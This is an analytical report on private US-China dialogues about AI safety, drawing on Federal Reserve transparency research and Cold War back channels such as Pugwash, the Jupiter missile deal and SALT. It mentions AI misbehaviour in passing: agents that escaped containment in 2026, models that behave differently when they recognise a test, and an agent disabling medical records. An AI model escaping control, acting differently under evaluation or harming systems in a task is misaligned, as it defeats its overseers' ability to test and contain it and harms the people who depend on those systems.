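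The people involved in IDAIS are easier to trace than its ideas. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, and all three have signed IDAIS statements. The Venice signatories asked states to encourage such institutes, according to a summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), and China set up its own the following year. But the Carnegie Endowment traces the institute to concerns that a small group of Chinese scientists first raised in the late 2010s, and also mentions Chinese participation in the Bletchley summit. IDAIS was probably one influence among several, and the same scientists might have founded the institute without it.

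The idea of red lines also spread. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 more than 200 leaders, Nobel laureates and experts, including the IDAIS signatory Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". They wanted governments to reach it by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so by early December.

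The closest match between a statement and official policy came in 2026. In April, the London signatories warned that non-state actors with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. A month later, Scott Bessent announced the plan for a US-China protocol on non-state actors. The timing suggests that the statement may have influenced the plan, but Bessent mentioned Anthropic's new Mythos model when he explained it, so the scientists and the officials may both have been reacting to the same news.

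Noema credits the Pugwash Conferences with influencing several arms-control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Governments signed that treaty in 1963, six years after the first conference. IDAIS is three years old, so the lack of a treaty is only weak evidence against it.

### What organizers should disclose

The most detailed advice on these choices appeared in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting, and Fynn Heide was one of its three authors. Guest and colleagues suggest that organizers keep who said what confidential and consider publishing a readout written by the participants. A readout can show that experts in both countries worry about the same risks. Without one, American and Chinese developers might each delay a safety measure because they assume the other side will never adopt it.

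The advice on names is more tentative. Withholding them protects participants from political attack and prevents one controversial guest from discrediting everyone else. But a readout attracts less attention if nobody knows who endorses it, and participants get no credit for helping. The suggested compromise, naming only some participants and saying so, satisfies Thompson's condition because readers know that some names are withheld.

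Scientists have sometimes chosen to be more open. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms, and invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organizer, thought this kept the public from seeing the conference as "a secretive meeting" whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement. Guest and colleagues suspect that most AI safety dialogues need candor more than public legitimacy, but advise organizers who need broad public acceptance to consider inviting journalists, as Berg did.

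The evidence behind the advice is thin. It draws on three earlier series or conferences, handbooks about violent conflicts and the judgment of its authors, who acknowledge having limited experience of safety dialogues. Later guidance has concentrated on what to discuss. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Organizers could publish an agenda built on such a comparison without revealing anything confidential, because the documents are already public.

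Guest and colleagues also advise organizers to take money from non-partisan sources. The public can partly check whether IDAIS does this because funders disclose their grants. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026, and Good Ventures reports that Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum's policy work. Neither funder is a government or an AI company, but both are American, and a reader in Beijing might distrust their money much as Americans once distrusted Cyrus Eaton's support for Pugwash.

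### Losing people or weakening the text

An employee who would speak frankly in a private meeting may stay away if she expects pressure to sign a public statement afterwards. The lists of IDAIS signatories give this worry some support. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only employee of a leading American AI developer who signed any of the first four statements, although Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, signed in Shanghai. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta. Their staff may have declined, or the organizers may never have invited them.

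Chinese companies were more willing to sign. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance both did so in Beijing. Organizers can also let people attend without signing, and may already do so. They name Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee in Shanghai, but he is not on their list of signatories.

Some participants accept even more exposure when the subject is less sensitive. Singapore's government organized a scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names participants from Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute. The event was meant to encourage investment in safety research, which is easier for people to discuss under their own names than a dangerous accident at their company.

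A statement can also lose its substance as people try to agree on it. If 30 participants must all accept each sentence, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a particular recommendation, the chance that it stays in is only about 21 percent. Real participants persuade one another, so the true chance is probably higher, but a single holdout can still remove a recommendation that nearly everyone supports.

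The IDAIS texts have become quite specific. The London signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". In the Paris Call, by contrast, companies promised outside testing only "where appropriate". The scientists could be firmer because most of them would not have to carry out what they recommended. A strong statement from people without the power to carry it out is therefore poor evidence that companies or governments would accept the same words.

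Organizers don't have to insist on unanimity. Guest and colleagues suggest that a readout could list questions on which participants were uncertain or disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related idea for parliaments, which could hide how each member voted but publish the totals. If 26 of 30 experts supported a mandatory delay, policymakers would learn more from that number than from a vague sentence that all 30 could sign.

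### What a published result leaves out

Publishing only the result of talks can hide what a government conceded to get it. For example, Washington and Beijing might announce a shared definition of an AI incident after American officials quietly promised, in the same talks, not to restrict a certain type of chip for a year. A promise like this, attached to an agreement but left out of its published text, is a side understanding. Readers who approve of the definition might still think the United States conceded too much for it, but they would have no way of learning about the promise.

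IDAIS participants have little to trade, since they can't promise chips or market access on anyone's behalf. But they can still drop a recommendation to keep a colleague on board, and outsiders may then wrongly conclude that the group agreed the subject was unimportant. For unofficial talks, publishing a list of rejected proposals without names would prevent most of these misunderstandings and protect participants better than a transcript would.

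Official talks need a stricter rule, under which "results" must include every promise either side made, even one on a different subject. If a promise has to stay secret for a time, the government could announce that an unpublished part exists and show it to an independent committee. This would satisfy Thompson's condition, but it relies on officials to admit that the unpublished part exists. A government that wants to hide what it conceded can publish an impressive set of results and say that they are complete.

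### Who gets a seat

Even a fully published result reflects whom the organizers invited. IDAIS names its convenors, but its website does not explain how they choose the other participants. Six people signed all four statements from Oxford to Shanghai. Three were original convenors, and two others, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, led organizations that ran the series. Inviting the same people again builds trust, but it also makes it more likely that members will keep agreeing with one another. No signatory's listed affiliation is with an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

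Guest and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing participants who are well connected, respect the rules of the meeting and want to solve the problem. Those criteria help a small group work together, but they also tend to exclude anyone who thinks the group has misunderstood the problem. Adding participants from other countries is also difficult. When Guest and colleagues wrote, the ten countries that had produced the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear American allies, so Chinese participants may feel outnumbered if organizers simply pick the leading experts from third countries.

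Organizers could publish their criteria and let outsiders nominate a few participants. Governments could also follow Kimmel's proposal and invite public comment before settling the agenda of the US-China AI dialogue. Officials could publish a list of possible topics and ask, for example, which events should trigger a warning between the two countries. A hospital might ask for a warning when an AI agent disables medical records, while a software company might ask for time to repair a flaw before anyone announces it.

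Large companies would probably send the longest and most expert comments, so officials should not treat the number of submissions as a measure of public opinion. American agencies normally have to consider public comments when they write regulations, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts foreign affairs from that requirement. Unless Congress changed the law, officials could ask the public what to discuss with China, ignore the comments, and never explain why they chose something else.

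## Does privacy make talks more candid and more useful?

Organizers who publish an agenda and a list of conclusions still keep the discussion itself private because they believe that people speak more frankly that way, and that what people say eventually reaches governments and helps them. These beliefs need separate tests, since scientists could be completely honest in a meeting that no official ever hears about, and a stiff exchange of prepared statements could still give a government a useful idea.

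Frankness is hard to study because closed meetings rarely leave a transcript. The best evidence comes from a committee of central bankers who assumed there was no full record of their discussions until they learned that one was being kept.

### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets short-term interest rates in the United States. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over the tapes, but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones too, after a five-year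 delay.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that publication would spoil the discussion. He said members needed to try out half-formed ideas, and that if they expected to see those ideas in print, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The members had not asked for the change and most did not expect it, so researchers can compare how they talked before and after. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) covers the 19 people who were members at the time, over roughly four years on either side of the discovery. It analyzes two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the economy using material they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, they discuss interest rates and have to react to the chairman's proposal and to one another.

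| Average change per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | up 10% (weak evidence) | up 30% |
| Separate statements | no clear change | down 16% |
| Questions | no clear change | down 29% |
| Numbers cited | up 53% | up 45% |

In the discussion of interest rates, members spoke for longer but less often and asked each other far fewer questions, which is roughly what Greenspan had feared.

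The averages are imperfect evidence because the Federal Reserve lightly edited the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions, and because the economy had changed. Hansen and his co-authors therefore also compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more. A former president of the St. Louis bank once remarked that a young bank president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more mildly. After 1993, newer members became less likely than experienced colleagues to interrupt or to use the language of dissent when the committee discussed rates. Editing and the economy affected both groups, so they do not easily explain the difference.

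*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study to use the discovery as a test, and it found evidence that publishing the transcripts made members more reluctant to object. In *The FOMC* (2005), Meade put the rate of disagreement over short-term interest rates in the meetings at about 30 percent, although only 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents.

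### Where the argument went

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, suspected that the disagreement had moved elsewhere. They found that voting members dissented from the chairman's proposal in 48 of 325 stated opinions between 1989 and 1992, and in 27 of 320 between 1994 and 1997. Dissents by governors fell from 17 to 5, while those by regional presidents fell only from 31 to 22.

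The governors work in the same building and can easily talk before a meeting, whereas the presidents have to travel to Washington. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that the governors met on the Monday before each committee meeting and had "a serious exchange of ideas." He described the next day's speeches as prepackaged. Greenspan had also warned Congress that members would settle their positions one on one beforehand.

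Meyer joined after the change, so he could not say whether such conversations had been rarer before it. The conversations also cannot fully explain the results of Hansen and colleagues, which became stronger when the governors were left out of the analysis. Still, the case is a warning to anyone who wants to open AI dialogues to the press. Participants could have their real discussion at dinner the night before, and observers in the meeting room might then learn less than they would from an honest summary of a closed session.

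### Fewer objections but better advice

Fewer objections do not necessarily lead to worse committee decisions. Hansen and his co-authors also measured members' influence by checking whose topics others later took up. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about, probably because they prepared more carefully once they knew outsiders would eventually read their words. On this evidence, the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

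Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, reach a similar conclusion from meetings between 1970 and 2008. They modeled how members choose between higher and lower interest rates to estimate how often each member recommended the right policy for the state of the economy. Publication reduced dissent but made correct recommendations more common overall. Private meetings did better in booms and published ones in recessions. The benefit came mainly from members who suppressed their own leanings to look competent and unbiased. The estimates depend heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe what the right interest rate would have been.

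Both studies count against the assumption that frank talk is also good advice. A member who always wants lower rates is being frank when he says so, but the committee may be better off if he doesn't say it.

At the Federal Reserve, publicity improved the prepared part of the meeting but damaged the part where people had to respond to each other. This suggests that participants in AI talks could publish the papers they bring, such as an engineer's account of how her company tests models for hacking ability, but keep their discussion of those papers private.

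### Lobbyists and rivals

Private talk can also be less selfish than people expect. Some theorists of democracy think publicity has a "civilizing" effect because people speaking in public have to appeal to the common good, while those behind closed doors can bargain for themselves. Naurin (2007), in *Backstage behaviour*, tested this idea on business lobbyists in Sweden and the European Union, who work in settings with different degrees of openness. His results favored the opposing view from negotiation theory, that openness can hinder problem solving and drive groups further apart.

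For his book *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin asked lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm how they would act in imaginary situations, and compared their answers with formerly confidential lobbying letters. He found that business lobbyists had to adapt to the norms of the forum they were addressing even in private, since a company that wants something from an official has to explain why the official should care.

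This is good news for people who fear that closed meetings turn into cynical bargaining, but it complicates the claim that privacy makes talks more candid. Participants in a dialogue on AI safety are expected to worry about safety. An executive who privately tells Chinese scientists that she is alarmed by her company's latest model may mean it, or she may be saying what is expected of her.

Neither central bankers nor lobbyists closely resemble citizens of rival states. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee share an employer and a task, and the listeners they worried about were outside the room. In talks between Americans and Chinese, the rival is also in the room, so privacy protects the participants much less.

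The Federal Reserve studies also imply that privacy matters only if it keeps people's words from whoever controls their careers. This fits the suspicion that confidentiality helps Chinese participants less than Americans, since the Chinese participants may have to report to the state. Americans may have more to fear from publicity than central bankers do, because being accused of helping an adversary is worse than being accused of misjudging inflation.

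Central bankers became more guarded even though their words would not be published for five years. A promise to release transcripts of AI talks after a similar delay would probably make participants more guarded too.

### The sealed boxes of 1962

Diplomatic records from the early 1960s show unusually clearly how private talks can help governments and how they can go wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how to police underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, and the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies.

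In September 1962, scientists at the tenth Pugwash conference, in London, discussed a way to reduce the need for inspectors. Sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", could record tremors on Soviet territory without a foreign crew. On 19 December, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and suggested three sites for such stations. Khrushchev referred to the Pugwash discussion, which makes this an unusually clear case of influence.

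The idea had changed by the time it reached the two leaders. Khrushchev described it as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He wrote that the Americans who signed the statement had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. Because the idea was deniable and belonged to nobody, each leader could believe that the other side had already committed to it.

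American government specialists then found that the three sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would help detect tremors, but Kennedy doubted they would help much in telling earthquakes from explosions. He wanted stations around Kamchatka and Tashkent, where earthquakes are common. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three. The scientists had given the governments something useful to discuss, but it took official review to find its flaw.

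### What "small" meant

The inspections themselves caused more trouble. In late October 1962 Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation at the disarmament talks, spoke briefly in New York with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. Both were serving officials, so this was a private conversation within Track 1. Dean (1963) gives his version in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He had instructions not to discuss numbers until Moscow accepted inspections in principle. When Kuznetsov asked whether Washington would settle for two or three inspections a year, Dean says he answered "emphatically no", but added that the Soviets would find the Americans reasonable if they accepted the principle.

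They met again after the American elections in November, each with a colleague. Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number of inspections, and Dean decided to say what he meant. The American formula was one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. The Soviets had said there were at most 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and 100 tremors would mean 20 inspections. Better instruments would allow Washington to come down to about eight or ten. Kuznetsov said Moscow would never agree to that many.

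An American who started from 20 inspections could honestly call eight a small number, while a Soviet official whose government had rejected all inspections a year earlier could easily take "small" to mean two or three.

By Dean's account, the November conversation should have removed any doubt. But in December Khrushchev wrote that Dean had indicated the United States might accept between two and four. Kennedy told him this was a misunderstanding, but in February Kuznetsov repeated the claim at a full session of the Geneva disarmament conference, this time giving the figure as three. Dean then wrote his account and asked the American delegation to place it in the conference record.

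Dean was defending himself more than three months after the event, but his story has some support. He says he reported the figure of eight to ten to the State Department at the time. Two or three was also an old Soviet figure. Kennedy says Moscow had mentioned it well before, and Dean says Kuznetsov read it aloud from a memorandum by Khrushchev. Khrushchev may have attached his own number to a vague American phrase. Historians also point to remarks that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, made to a Soviet scientist as a second possible source of the low figure. The Soviets may also have understood Dean and seen an advantage in pretending otherwise.

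Whatever its cause, the confusion was damaging. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited Khrushchev in April 1963, reported that the Soviet leader felt he had been made to look foolish. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections because he believed the Americans would then sign, but Washington had asked for more.

The same confusion may have led Khrushchev to make the concession. In July 1962 Llewellyn Thompson, the departing American ambassador in Moscow, predicted that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections a year at most and "probably none", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Thompson's final talks there. Five months later Khrushchev offered two or three.

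The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, reports that Washington came down to seven inspections, Moscow refused to go above three, and the talks stalled. A clearer conversation might not have saved them, because the most Moscow would allow may always have been less than Washington could accept. Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that inspectors would locate his missiles, and Kennedy had to satisfy Congress.

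The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, so it needed neither inspectors nor black boxes. If Pugwash deserves some credit for the treaty, as its admirers believe, the credit must be for something other than its best-documented proposal.

Dean's instructions, not privacy, made him vague, and he was just as careful in formal sessions. But a formal session leaves a transcript that both sides can check. Two people who talk privately can avoid disputes over what was said by writing down any number they discussed and exchanging the note before they leave. The word "major" in Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI could cause the same kind of dispute as "small" did, and the public does not know whether anyone wrote down what it means.

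### Limits on missile defense

Scholars have made a stronger claim for unofficial talks, that they helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two sites defended against missiles. Soviet leaders at first saw no reason to restrict weapons that protect people. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash meetings that a country facing such defenses would just build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, indignantly rejected this argument when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made it to him in June 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

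The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), attributes part of the change to Soviet scientists who heard the argument at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, and then made it to officials at home. His evidence includes Soviet documents, memoirs and interviews. Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), begins with the American strategists and scientists who worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. He argues that they first won over their own government, and that their ideas then reached Moscow through official negotiations as well as unofficial meetings, including Pugwash.

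Soviet leaders also had reasons to change their minds that did not depend on scientists' meetings. Their missile defense system around Moscow was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack. In 1969 the United States decided to deploy a system too, so a treaty would restrain the Americans as well. New missiles that each carried several warheads were making defenses easier to overwhelm.

Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the Soviet leadership in July 1967 to accept limits on missile defense, although his secret work had kept him away from Pugwash. He may have picked up the argument from colleagues who attended or worked it out for himself, which makes the influence of the talks even harder to judge.

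Evangelista's evidence makes it likely that the meetings helped the argument spread among Soviet scientists and reach officials sooner, but it is much harder to show that the treaty would have failed without them. The argument was not secret, since American scientists also published it in magazines. But the private meetings gave Soviet scientists several years to raise objections with people they had come to know, which may have persuaded them more than an article could.

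### Fifteen years of nuclear talks with China

An unofficial dialogue can also run for years without leading to official talks. From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts and officials met regularly in a Track 1.5 series called the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue. The US government funded it and hoped it would lead to official talks on nuclear weapons.

David Santoro and Robert Gromoll reviewed the series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). They thought it had helped each country understand the other's nuclear policy, but acknowledged that it had not produced the official dialogue Washington wanted. Santoro's research institute, the Pacific Forum in Hawaii, helped run the series and had reason to stress its benefits, so this acknowledgment is more persuasive than the praise. The US government stopped funding the series in 2019.

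Officials from the two countries held arms control talks in November 2023, four years after the series ended. China suspended them in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The state of the wider relationship seems to have mattered more than how well the experts understood each other.

Candor is hard to recognize, even in private talks. American and Chinese experts resumed unofficial nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024, and Santoro later told Reuters that the Americans worried China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants assured them that it would not. They may have been sincere, but China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so any Chinese diplomat would say the same in public. A private remark is better evidence of candor when it departs from the speaker's official position, particularly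 if it is awkward for the speaker.

By this standard, there is fairly good evidence that the group on military AI that met in Thailand was candid, since its members admitted early confusion over definitions and doubts about accident claims, even though these admissions didn't make them look good.

### Tracing ideas into the AI agreements

Participants make modest claims about their influence. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman said that Track 2 can never claim better access than official talks, and that he hopes it contributes better ideas than governments would otherwise have. Several ideas from unofficial meetings and papers later appeared in official talks, but each could also have come from another source.

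| Idea in the official talks | Earlier unofficial version | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Experts' published suggestions for the official talks, by spring 2024 | US policy since 2022 |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors (May 2026) | Warning from the IDAIS scientists in London, April 2026 | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, April 2026 |
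| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Exercises on AI accidents in the Thailand group | Existing military hotlines, and OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 |
| Comparing tests of models before release (Bessent's speech, November 2026) | Guest and Williams's list of topics, 2024 | Existing practice at AI companies |
| Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent's account, November 2026) | The Thailand group's draft code of conduct, around 2020 | US military policy since 2012 |

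The nuclear statement is the most important of these agreements and among the hardest to credit to unofficial talks. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, before the official AI talks in Geneva, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment, so Washington did not need a Track 2 group to suggest the idea. Unofficial meetings could still have helped persuade Beijing, and a Chinese participant or official would be best placed to say whether they did.

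Human involvement in other military decisions has been official policy for even longer. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When Bessent spoke in November 2026 of keeping "human judgment" in command, the phrase was already in his own government's policy.

The incident channel is a better candidate. The Thailand group had rehearsed AI accidents, and its American members were in contact with the Pentagon, so the idea could have reached officials through them. But governments have set up hotlines for dangerous accidents since the 1960s, and an official who knew nothing about the group could easily have proposed one for AI.

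A long list of suggestions can match topics in later official talks by chance. Guest and Williams suggested 16 topics for unofficial talks in 2024, including joint efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading and lines that developers should not cross. If each topic had an independent 10 percent chance of appearing in later official talks for some unrelated reason, the chance of at least one match would be about 81 percent. Their summary of topics does not mention a communication line for reporting incidents, which became the most concrete result of the 2026 talks.

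The subjects missing from the official commitments are also informative. In July 2026 Ryan Hass thought that AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the issues most likely to drive the official talks, and Edelman wondered whether the two presidents could discuss anything as sensitive as biological terrorism. The commitments published in September mention neither subject. Their wording is general enough to cover both, and officials may have discussed them privately, but the text contains no evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue influenced it.

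Even when a Track 2 participant makes a real contribution, privacy may have played no part in it. Guest and Williams cite three published proposals for what the official talks of 2024 should cover. Hass co-wrote two of them, and an official could have found those ideas in print.

Experts have continued to make suggestions in public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a public event at Brookings in October, where Kyle Chan suggested that the two countries start by sharing limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and share more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to build test environments that actually contain a model, and on models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

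Influence can also run from governments to unofficial talks. Sarah Beran's account of how military contacts resumed after 2022 is the clearest statement by a former official that unofficial US-China meetings helped, but in that case the American government supplied the ideas. On the Chinese side, Chan told the Brookings audience that it matters to have "that kind of green light from the top". If Chinese experts become more willing to discuss AI incidents because Beijing has already decided to cooperate, an unofficial paper on the subject will appear shortly before an official agreement. The paper will look like the cause of the agreement, even though both followed from Beijing's decision to cooperate.

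### Telling influence from coincidence

An idea that appears in both a dialogue and an agreement is weaker evidence of influence the more likely it was to appear in the agreement anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a dialogue influenced an agreement, then finds that the agreement contains an idea the dialogue had discussed. If such a match would occur 90 percent of the time with influence and 60 percent of the time without it, because the idea is so common, the observer should raise the estimate only to about 27 percent.

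Now suppose the agreement repeats an unusual definition from the dialogue's unpublished draft. If that would happen half the time when the dialogue influenced the agreement but only 2 percent of the time when it didn't, the estimate should rise to about 86 percent. Distinctive wording is therefore much better evidence of influence than a shared subject. A shared mistake would be better still, because two groups are unlikely to make the same odd error independently.

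To make that comparison, researchers need drafts with reliable dates. Organizers could deposit a sealed copy of each draft with a library or university archive, for release once the relevant official talks are over. The Thailand group's code of conduct and its guidelines for investigating AI accidents would be good drafts to start with. If the United States and China ever publish a definition of an AI incident, anyone could check whether it resembles what the group wrote.

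Officials' own records would help even more. An internal memorandum that recommends an idea and names the dialogue it came from would settle most doubts, as Khrushchev's reference to Pugwash does for the black boxes. Such references may be rare for talks on AI, because an American official who wants a proposal to survive in Washington has good reason not to mention that it came from a meeting with Chinese experts. The lack of any acknowledgment is therefore only weak evidence that a dialogue had no effect.

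## Do agreements reached in secret last?

An agreement that a few people reach in private has to hold up after everyone else learns of it. Ministers whom the negotiators bypassed may resent it, legislators may suspect that the published text is incomplete, and a later government may not feel bound by a promise it never heard about. Two secret Cold War bargains are good cases for studying such damage because the United States has since released many of the files. A third, with Iran, is recent enough that several of the negotiators have described it themselves.

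An agreement can last in one sense but not another. Two governments may keep all their promises but agree on nothing further, and a government may obey a treaty for years without its legislature ever approving it.

### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy was demanding their removal. On 27 October Nikita Khrushchev publicly asked the United States to withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return. That evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, provided Moscow kept the deal secret. The next morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. When Dobrynin later brought a letter that put the bargain in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back.

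President Kennedy let eight advisers know about his promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey and misled almost everyone else. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts his telephone calls to three former presidents on the day of Khrushchev's announcement. He told Dwight Eisenhower that he could not get into a deal over Turkey, and he told Harry Truman that he had rejected one. Confidential oversight can't work if officials lie to the overseers, as Secretary of State Dean Rusk did in January 1963. Rusk knew about the promise but assured senators in a closed hearing that the removal of the Jupiters had nothing to do with Cuba.

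The secret hurt Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN. Early in the crisis he had privately suggested that the United States might have to trade away some bases. A magazine article that December portrayed him as an appeaser, and letters in the National Security Archive's *Documents Record how Kennedy Administration Buried Quid Pro Quo* implicate the president as the source of the attack.

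The Americans kept their promise. In April 1963 the Air Force dismantled the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, as well as those in Italy, with instructions to make them "unidentifiable". Air Force leaders did not know about the deal, according to the National Security Archive (2023). American diplomats had persuaded the Turkish and Italian governments to give up the missiles, partly by promising the protection of newer ones on submarines. Some Italians suspected a trade anyway. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, reported their suspicions to the American embassy, according to an account republished by Portside.

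The secret came out slowly. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death, hinted at an understanding about the missiles in Turkey. In 1980 the historian Barton Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, used newly declassified papers to show that the president had privately made a "hedged promise" to withdraw them. In 1982 former advisers admitted that there had been a private assurance. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, did not acknowledge until 1989 that he had edited the memoir to hide how explicit the deal was. Pentagon reviewers were still blacking out references to the Turkish Jupiter missiles in 2012 (Unredacted, 2012).

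The deal held as a bargain between two leaders. It required a single action that the Americans could finish in six months, while both men were still in power, and the Americans already considered the missiles they gave up obsolete.

The harm came from the public version of events, in which Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had given way. Politicians and officials concluded that firmness alone wins a nuclear crisis. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser who had helped keep the secret, wrote in 1988 that he and the others had misled their colleagues, successors and allies into believing this. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not among the eight advisers who knew of the deal, and a year later he was president. Some historians suspect that the false lesson made him less willing to compromise over Vietnam. It may have, but he had many other reasons for what he did there.

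Khrushchev suffered too, because he could not show critics or the Cubans what he had gained. His handling of Cuba was among the complaints when the Soviet leadership removed him in 1964. Nur Bilge Criss writes in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* that the crisis also damaged American relations with Turkey over future commitments to its security.

Another part of the 1962 settlement was public but vague. Kennedy had offered not to invade Cuba, on conditions that Fidel Castro never met. In August 1970 a Soviet diplomat asked whether the United States still stood by the understanding. Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, searched the files and found no formal agreement. Nixon chose to confirm the understanding, but a president who wanted a confrontation could have replied that there was nothing to confirm. The two governments clarified it that autumn after a dispute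 over a Soviet submarine base in Cuba.

### How a back channel broke a deadlock

Kissinger was by then running a much busier secret channel with Dobrynin, who was still the Soviet ambassador. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and a year later they were stuck. The Soviets wanted a treaty on missile defenses first and limits on offensive missiles later. Nixon insisted on both together, because his planned defense system was the best thing he had to trade for limits on the Soviet missile buildup.

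Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* follows the next five months through recordings that Nixon secretly made in the White House. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and proposed a compromise. The United States would accept a treaty on missile defenses if the Soviets stopped building new launchers for long-range land-based missiles while the two sides negotiated further limits. Dobrynin reported in February that the Soviet leadership agreed in principle. The channel then stalled for two months, and Dobrynin attributed the delay to the Communist Party congress. In late April Moscow accepted the outline.

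The secretaries of state and defense did not know the channel existed, and neither did Gerard Smith, who led the official American delegation. Nixon distrusted Smith and feared leaks, but he also wanted the credit. He once told his chief of staff he suspected that Kissinger's position on SALT was driven in good part by a wish to outdo the Secretary of State, William Rogers. Preventing leaks is a respectable reason for secrecy, but the other motives would have looked bad in public.

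In May the front channel and the back channel came into conflict. Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, outlined a proposal at dinner and then elaborated on it for five hours during a boat trip. It was very close to what Kissinger had offered in secret, but Smith took it for a new Soviet idea and reported it to Washington. On 11 May Kissinger rang Dobrynin to complain that "our channel is not working properly", according to a transcript published by the State Department. Kissinger would now have to help draft Smith's reply to Semenov while pretending never to have discussed the subject. "No one knows I have talked with you," he said. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov, who he said was famous for talking for five hours, had no authority to propose anything.

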